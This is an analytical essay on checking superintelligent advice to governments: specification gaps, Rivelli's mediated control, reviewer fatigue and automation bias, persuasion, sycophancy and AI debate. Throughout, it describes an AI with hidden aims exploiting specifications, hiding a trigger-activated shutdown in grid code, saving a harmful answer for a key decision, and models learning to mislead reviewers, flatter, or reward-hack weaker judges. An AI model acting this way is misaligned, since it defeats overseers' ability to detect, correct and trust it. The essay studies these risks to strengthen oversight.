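Most of what a ministry wants has no formal standard that fully captures it. Suppose a ministry asks a superintelligence for a program that distributes 10,000 doses of vaccine. Officials write a specification, a formal description of what the program must do. It requires that no clinic receive more doses than its refrigerators can hold and that the total not exceed 10,000. The system returns a program that sends every clinic zero doses, with a proof that the program meets the specification on every possible input. The proof checker accepts the proof because sending no doses satisfies both requirements.

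The officials add a rule that all the doses must go out if there is room for them. The next program, which also comes with a valid proof, sends all 10,000 to a city hospital with large refrigerators and none to the twenty village clinics. The officials can add a rule about fairness, but each new rule fixes only a gap that somebody has noticed. A careless programmer would hit some of these gaps by accident, but a superintelligence with its own aims could search for programs that obey every written rule and serve those aims wherever the rules don't apply.

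*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for a company that sells software verification, argues that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) observes that formally verified systems can still have bugs, because their specifications or assumptions can be wrong. Until recently, the cost of proofs was the more obvious obstacle, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) notes that verified code is still too expensive for most production software.

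AI can also write the specification. In one test summarised by ScienceToStartup, Claude produced arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, but the benchmark's own stricter scoring accepted 81.3%. The gap suggests that people can disagree about whether a specification is right even for small exercises with a known purpose. The test is weak evidence of how often an AI would capture what a ministry means by a fair distribution.

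### Checking in the laboratory

Physical experiments can also test an answer without anyone understanding where it came from. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins meant to bind to chosen targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and pick candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound.

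An adviser that is wrong nearly nine times in ten can be useful here, though it normally wouldn't be, because the test identifies the failures and they waste only laboratory time. If each design had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%, and 40 designs would raise it to 99%. Real designs for the same target tend to fail together, so the true odds are probably lower.

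A laboratory test gives weaker protection than a proof for two reasons. First, it covers only what the laboratory measured, so a protein that binds its target may still be poisonous or break down in the blood. Trials in people can test for these problems, but they take years. Second, a checker can read a proof without running anything, but someone has to make a protein before testing it. If the oracle designed the protein to do harm, the technician who makes it has already carried out part of the oracle's plan.

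### Rivelli's mediated control

Much of what a government does is a continuous process, such as balancing a power grid or assigning hospital beds, and nobody can submit each step for checking. *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes that people check the program that runs the process. Rivelli notes that institutions in surgery, aviation and nuclear power make fallible people follow checklists and fixed procedures. Language models are also unreliable, partly because they generate words by sampling from probabilities, so he finds it paradoxical to restrain people with rules and then give control to a machine that isn't bound by any.

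His "mediated control" has four parts. An advanced AI acts as a "meta-programmer", which designs algorithms and general methods for producing them but never itself runs systems such as a power grid or a hospital. It hands over only deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. People then decide whether and how to use them, ideally through elected bodies or even a referendum. Ordinary computers run the chosen algorithms or, where full automation isn't feasible, trained staff follow them exactly.

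Rivelli would require the AI to write its code in modules that engineers can test one at a time, and to document what each module does and how it serves the whole. Engineers would test the modules separately, then together, then as a complete system, using extreme inputs, deliberate attacks and simulated faults, with formal proof for the most critical parts. Human experts would review the results and send the design back for revision, and monitoring would continue once the program is in use. Rivelli would also train the AI mainly on science and engineering, so that it learns less about manipulating people.

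Where the code is almost too complex for people to follow, he would let experts ask the AI to explain it. This is a weak point, because the reviewers would then rely on an untrusted AI to understand its code, and a persuasive explanation could get a flawed module approved.

Rivelli concedes that no framework can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced AI that intends to deceive. He argues that his own still leaves it fewer opportunities, because the algorithms in control cannot deceive. But a program with no intentions of its own can still carry out the AI's. The AI could write a grid controller that worked perfectly until it received one particular 64-bit number, then cut power to the hospitals. Engineers testing a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A proof covering every input could rule out such a shutdown if the specification forbade it.

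### Fixed rules and predictable behaviour

A deterministic program is not necessarily predictable, though Rivelli expects it to be. One simple procedure repeatedly halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, but 111 steps from 27, with the number climbing as high as 9,232 along the way. The procedure involves no randomness and a child could carry it out, but it is hard to predict the 111 steps or the peak of 9,232 without doing the arithmetic.

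He calls this problem "weak emergence", meaning behaviour that nobody can foresee except by running the program. He proposes preferring algorithms that engineers have proved free of it, and relying on testing and monitoring when no proof is available. He also acknowledges that language models are deterministic at the lowest level. With sampling turned off, a model will generally give the same reply to the same prompt, but it is still too complex for anyone to work out that reply in advance. Determinism is therefore not a sufficient reason to trust these algorithms, rather than the meta-programmer itself, to run the grid.

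Determinism has practical benefits: investigators can replay an accident exactly, and a program that doesn't learn while in use stays the program that people approved. Proofs about the program give stronger assurance. People can know that a library won't crash on the inputs covered by a proof without understanding all 18,000 of its instructions. Rivelli expected full verification of very complex AI-written code to be out of reach in the near term. The library proofs make verification more feasible for simple properties such as not crashing, but barely more feasible for properties such as treating patients fairly.

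Even a fully understood program can have unpredictable effects once people respond to it. Suppose a simple algorithm closes the schools in any district that reports more than 100 infections a week. Parents who need the schools open may stop having their children tested, so that the reported number falls while the epidemic grows, even though the program follows its rules exactly.

The AI only advises until people decide to adopt a program. The program then acts many times a second without anyone approving each action beforehand, so adopting it is more like passing a law than approving an order. Rivelli worries that other AI systems could influence this decision by spreading false news among the voters or officials who make it.

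### How much advice could take this form

Nobody seems to have measured what share of policy, medical or strategic advice people could check before acting on it, but some examples give a rough idea of the limits of such checking.

| Advice | What people can check first | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A timetable for vaccine deliveries | Whether it obeys every listed rule | Whether the list leaves out something important |
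| A new vaccine | Binding in the laboratory, then protection and safety in trials | Harms too rare or too slow for a trial to show |
| A six-week school closure | The calculations behind the forecast | How families will behave, and what would have happened otherwise |
| A threat to close the border | Whether the law allows it | How the neighbouring government will respond |

Medicine probably has the largest share of advice that people can check, since doctors treat many similar patients and can run trials. But trials measure how well a treatment works on average, and a patient deciding on a risky operation needs to know how it will go for them. Policymakers have fewer chances to experiment because a country has only one economy and rarely faces the same crisis twice. Strategic advice may be the hardest to check, because testing a surprise move reveals it to the other side, which then adapts.

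Rivelli accepts that fixed rules may not be able to control climate change, the world economy or large social changes, and that governments may return to neural networks to manage them. Critics might say that his caution would produce a "poor" singularity, one that avoids disaster but can't solve the most important problems. He answers that governments could use verified algorithms for safety-critical systems and combine them with other AI elsewhere, under supervision.

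Breaking advice into parts can raise the share of it that people can check. The ministry could demand a proof that the software behind the school forecast computes the published model correctly, and could use a few classrooms to test the model's assumptions about infection. It would still have to judge whether the model fits the whole country, and no check can settle how many weeks of schooling a life is worth. Debate between AI systems is one attempt to help people judge the parts that no test covers. A ministry that refused all uncheckable advice from machines would still have to decide whether to open or close the schools, probably on the advice of human experts whose forecasts it can't check in advance either.

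## How well people review machine advice

Most advice reaches an official without a proof or a trial to support it, so someone has to judge it. Reviewers make mistakes even on work they know how to judge, such as reading a mammogram or spotting a command that would wipe a company's files. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) gather decades of research on these mistakes and apply it to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps and may ask a person's permission along the way. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising a machine for long periods wears down the attention and skill the job requires.

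### Following the machine's suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

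Anchoring, a related bias, can affect even attentive reviewers. People who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to settle near it. An official who would have ordered 20,000 doses unaided might read that the system recommends 60,000, think hard about it, and order 50,000. Mitchell and colleagues note that an explanation can also act as an anchor, so giving reasons does not always improve the review.

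Busy reviewers also look for quick signs of quality. In studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, users took a fluent style or citations as evidence that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they work most of the time.

### Rare harm and false alarms

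Suppose the health ministry's system gives 100,000 answers a year and one in 1,000 would do harm. A careful reviewer catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. That makes 90 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms, so the share of flags that are right is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The reviewer's colleagues will find nothing wrong with more than 98 of every 100 answers the reviewer flags for them to re-examine. They will probably complain, and the reviewer will hear about each false alarm within days. A harmful answer that got through may take years to cause visible damage, and people may never trace the damage back to it. The reviewer therefore gets prompt and frequent feedback that encourages flagging less.

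The table compares this reviewer with a laxer one, who catches half of the harmful answers and flags 0.5% of the good ones, and with an official who signs everything without reading it.

| Reviewer | Harmful answers stopped | False alarms | Flags that are right | All decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 of 100 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 95.0% |
| Laxer | 50 of 100 | about 500 | 9.1% | 99.5% |
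| Signs everything | 0 of 100 | 0 | none made | 99.9% |

The official who reads nothing would score higher than the careful reviewer on the share of correct decisions. The careful reviewer causes about 56 needless checks for each harmful answer stopped. Those checks are worthwhile if the harm is a poisonous vaccine and each check takes an hour, but not if the harm is a misspelt leaflet.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had no machine advising them. A reviewer looking for the rare errors of an adviser that is nearly always right faces the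 same difficulty, and automation bias adds to it.

### Approval fatigue

Some of the best recent measurements come from coding agents, many of which ask for approval before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

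The company also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who face a long run of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

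Anthropic published these results to promote an automated check that replaces most of the requests. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people guarding their own work might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful. The stakes were equally low throughout, so they don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Hasty testers may have contributed to the fall, though, by clicking through more requests and so making up more of the later group.

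Even an alert reviewer could not properly judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, users were given too little information in the request. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, tired users lack self-control, and users who see only the file's name lack epistemic access.

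Scrutiny also appears to decline over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, so the trend alone is weak evidence that they became careless.

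*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's actions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing can also create more work, because agents are built to respond by looking for another way, which may also need permission. Practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

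Experienced users seem to change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). That may be a sensible use of limited attention when mistakes are easy to undo. It would be a poor way to supervise the release of a vaccine, because nobody can take back a dose once a patient has received it.

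### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with giving routine work to machines and leaving people to handle the exceptions. People keep their skills by practising on routine cases. If a machine takes those cases, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what the system is currently doing. The operator must still take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. As the machine improves, the operator has to take over less often and is less prepared to do so.

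There is some evidence that doctors may become less skilled at a task after they start using AI for it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop.

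Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn to be wary of AI agents as they did of search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step in a long plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough while the systems keep changing. The first objection applies less to an oracle, which takes no steps of its own, but the second applies more strongly, since an official who has learned one system's typical mistakes may find that its successor makes different ones.

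Tired reviewers can also damage a system trained on their approvals. Training then favours whatever people approve when tired, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, and this makes it even easier for the next reviewer to approve without thinking. This loop can arise without anyone intending harm. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk but don't measure it.

### Whether the pair does better than either alone

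Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs tended to do worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

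Adding the AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but when the AI outperformed people, adding them tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when to ignore advice about it. People would nearly always be worse at the task than a superintelligence, so this evidence suggests they would usually lower its accuracy. The ministry might still want people to review its advice, because accuracy on a test doesn't measure protection against a system with flawed goals. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they used much weaker AI than today's.

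Hernström and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2025 from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In the ordinary arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. A single radiologist read most of those scored as low-risk, while two still read the riskiest. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with ordinary screening, with 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false alarms. The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The results suggest that people do better when a system directs their attention to the cases that need it, although they then depend on the system to choose those cases well.

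Reviewers would also find it easier to know when to step in if the adviser flagged questions it couldn't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

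Suppose two advisers each know the answers to 80 of the ministry's 100 questions. The first guesses on 59% of the other 20, so the official receives about 92 answers, 12 of them wrong. The second guesses on 4%, so the official receives about 81 answers, one of them wrong. The second adviser is more useful, but because its errors are rare, an official who has read 80 correct answers in a row is likely to be less alert to a wrong one.

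### The Maven system and the Minab school strike

Reviewers in a war have much less time than reviewers in a ministry. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the two countries' forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

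That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but reviewers work in parallel, and planners had selected many targets before the war. If a proper check took half an hour, 21 people working at any one time could have checked 1,000 targets in a day. The public reports don't include how many people did the work or how long each check took. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow.

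A primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was hit on the first day. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two US cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early in the Pentagon's inquiry, investigators concluded that the United States was probably responsible and suspected outdated targeting data, according to a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

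Journalists have given different accounts of what caused the strike on the Iranian school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which relied on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, reports that the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a US target list for years. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. People would normally have reviewed the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but with outdated information they had little reason to doubt it. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

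Bloomberg's later investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, attributed a larger role to the software. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had used the site's outdated military label and recommended the site as a target for the first day. They said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. The previous administration had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare.

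Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

Both accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and they disagree less than the headlines suggest. In both, people had left a wrong entry in the records, and human review and final approval of the target did not protect the school. They differ over whether Maven's recommendation made reviewers less likely to question the entry. If it did, this was a case of automation bias, because reviewers would have taken the recommendation as fresh confirmation when it only repeated the old mistake. Otherwise, human review still failed, but for lack of current information.

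### What improves review

Some remedies make people think before they see the advice. In *To trust or to think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose changes that would reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide first and could then revise their choice, some had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company competing for customers has a reason to leave them out.

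Better information also helps, though it has drawbacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested what people approve when a request includes more information about its context and consequences. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary request, 32.5% when a plain chronological log added more facts, and 24.2% when the fullest display organised those same facts around consequences. Most of the improvement came from the added facts, and the difference between the log and the fullest display could be due to chance.

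Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the remedy stopped far more unsafe requests than legitimate ones. In the ministry, where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the same changes in approval would stop about 31 more harmful answers a year and block about 5,800 more good ones. Real officials might react differently to such rare harm, but a remedy that does well in a balanced test can still block many good answers for each harmful one it stops in practice.

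Planted errors, or canaries, deal more directly with the rarity of real errors. A supervisor slips known mistakes in among the answers and records whether the reviewer catches them. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If one answer in 100 were a planted error and the careful reviewer caught 90% of them, about one flag in six would be correct, instead of one in 56. The reviewer would have more to find and would learn promptly about each planted error they missed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed canaries to decide when a reviewer needs a break or retraining. The method works only for mistakes that somebody can think to plant, and reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

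Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Research on attention supports rotation and breaks, and aviation already limits pilots' hours. But Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of these measures on people who oversee AI agents. They also suggest watching for falling review times or fewer disagreements as signs of fatigue, but warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

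Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may work better than asking them to concentrate harder. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because users may reject many plans as unsuitable rather than unsafe, but people evidently read the plans. An official could likewise approve one vaccination campaign, with firm limits on doses and districts, rather than 400 separate deliveries. The software would then have to enforce the limits, since no person would see each delivery.

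Machines can also check people's work. The Decoder reported that, after Minab, some targeting experts proposed automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a human reviewer. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, a military can't learn whether its tools are reducing mistakes.

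Reviewing more slowly is the simplest remedy, but it needs staff. Spending 20 minutes carefully reading each of the ministry's 100,000 answers would take about 33,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 20 full-time reviewers. The ministry could hire them or ask the system fewer questions.

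## Judging advice that is beyond the reviewer's understanding

Extra reviewers and extra time help only with mistakes that the reviewers could recognise. Suppose the health ministry gives one official a week to examine a superintelligence's vaccine design, with a 40-page justification. The official knows a lot of biology and reads every page, but the argument depends on immunology that no human has worked out. The official can check whether the pages contradict each other, whether the system answers objections readily, and whether it writes like an expert, but a false justification could pass all of these checks. The system's past record is better evidence, but a system with hidden aims could give good advice for years and save its one bad answer for an important decision.

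When an official can't check advice with a proof or a trial, their approval depends on how convincing the advice is. They can still veto it, but they have no reliable way of knowing when they should.

### Training on approval

The problem gets worse if engineers train the system on the official's approvals. Let c be the share of answers that are correct. If the official approves a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the overall approval rate is

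c × a + (1 − c) × b

Suppose 60% of a system's answers are correct, and the official reviewing them approves 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 70%. If the system learns to be right 70% of the time, approval rises to 75%. If it instead learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, and the official approves 65% of them, approval rises to 80%. Training favours whichever change raises approval more easily. If the official can't tell correct answers from wrong ones at all, being right more often doesn't raise the approval rate, so training doesn't reward it.

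Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that models can learn to mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. They trained small language models on rewards that imitated human judgement. Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes each to judge answers about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes each to judge computer programs. Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output from the trained models than from the same models before training, though it was barely more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the passage task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

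The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that reviewers look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

These reviewers lacked time rather than ability, and more time would probably have helped them. But a similar failure has since appeared with a less capable judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with a smaller AI model judging whether each solution was correct. As training went on, the judge gave increasingly high marks while the solutions became less accurate, and this happened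 sooner with a weaker judge.

### How persuasive AI has become

The largest measurements of AI persuasion come from studies of political opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash bonuses, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the first two experiments combined, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which is a bad sign for reviewers who don't understand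 the advice they are judging.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. A ministry could impose the same limits on its AI adviser. The adviser would still be able to persuade people, since those debaters moved opinion by nearly 10 points, and the limits would also reduce the useful information the official receives.

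The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate ones did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up. Most of the persuasive effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. But that helps little if a ministry has to act on the advice within days.

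In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every chatbot tested changed people's views on immigration more than a human advocate did. But the comparison favoured the chatbots, because they held a conversation while the advocate appeared in a video of at most a minute.

AI models do seem to become more persuasive as they become more capable, but slowly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. On average, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. Among models whose own developers had carried out the final stages of training, there was no reliable trend with size. Those final stages mattered more than size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed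 by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Models made less accurate claims when they were pushed to be more persuasive. The instruction that made models most persuasive was to argue with plenty of facts and evidence, and it cut the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Larger size did not cause the drop, because larger models made more accurate claims when the researchers gave every model the same final training. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not hold for a superintelligence.

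### Flattery

An adviser can also win approval by agreeing with the reviewer. According to research reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), human raters are more likely to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes favors agreement over truth. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

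Flattery can affect judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which a flattering model raised participants' ratings of how right they had been in a conflict by 1.06 points on the study's scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.51. Participants also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. A flattering adviser could likewise make an official who already favours closing the schools more certain without making them better informed.

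Challenging the adviser is a less useful test than it seems. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. The question contains no new information, so the model may be giving up a correct answer because it has learned that people who ask this are usually unhappy with the answer.

Some conversations may weaken a person's judgement more generally. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users rated the riskier conversations higher than average, so training on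 those ratings could encourage more of them.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In some transcripts, however, users who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back regretting them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The equivalent in the ministry would be an official who asks the system whether saving 500 lives is worth two months of lost schooling, then copies the answer into a memo. The system would have made the value judgement, even if the official understood every word.

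### Debate

The best-known remedy is to give the reviewer a second AI with a reason to disagree with the first. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called "debate", in 2018. Suppose the ministry asks whether a vaccine design is safe. One AI argues that it is, the other argues that it isn't, and they respond to each other's claims over several rounds. The official reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training is zero-sum, and both AIs learn to argue in whatever way wins.

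The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. A false conclusion supported by valid reasoning must rest on at least one false claim, and the honest debater needs to find only one. Suppose the case for safety rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of those on ten simple facts. The official can't check all 1,000 facts, but the honest debater can point to a false claim among the first ten, then to a false one beneath it, then to a false fact beneath that. The official has then seen 30 statements and has to judge one, perhaps whether a particular protein occurs in the human heart. If lies usually lose in this way, training should favour honesty even though the official couldn't assess the whole argument.

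This depends on the honest debater being able to find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes arguments in which one part is false but neither debater can work out which. In its example, a dishonest debater argues that a 600-digit number is prime by claiming that it has no factor in one range of numbers, none in the next, and so on. A quick mathematical test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor. The honest debater would then know that at least one of the ranges contains a factor, but finding out which could take longer than the age of the universe.

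The official could run the quick test for prime numbers, but most subjects have no such test, and the honest debater can only say that something in the argument must be wrong, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument. The proposed solution is for the critic to estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of naming the false one. Small doubts about many parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole, and an opponent who can't locate the error either will struggle to show that the estimates are wrong. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that a tired or biased official would weigh the estimates correctly.

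### Debates judged by people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people across five set-ups. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and the experimenters arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers in three short turns each. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to defend either the true or the false answer.

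The improvement is real, but people still did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The group that saw debates also started lower, so the two groups ended about 9 points apart. Confidence helped predict accuracy. Among participants who had read a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Only 28% were that confident, so an official who acted only when that confident would have to set most questions aside.

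Skilful rhetoric can undo some of the benefit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. Judges tended to move towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the experiment shows that such rhetoric can work but doesn't measure how much it matters in a typical debate.

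### Debates judged by weaker AI

An official with 100,000 answers to review would probably delegate much of the judging to AI, and debate has had mixed results with AI judges. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges with no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's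 first statement, so the ministry might not need a long debate. However, five pairings is a small sample. A superintelligent critic would easily be better than a human judge at recognising right solutions, but a judge who can't follow the biology would often be unable to check the critic's points.

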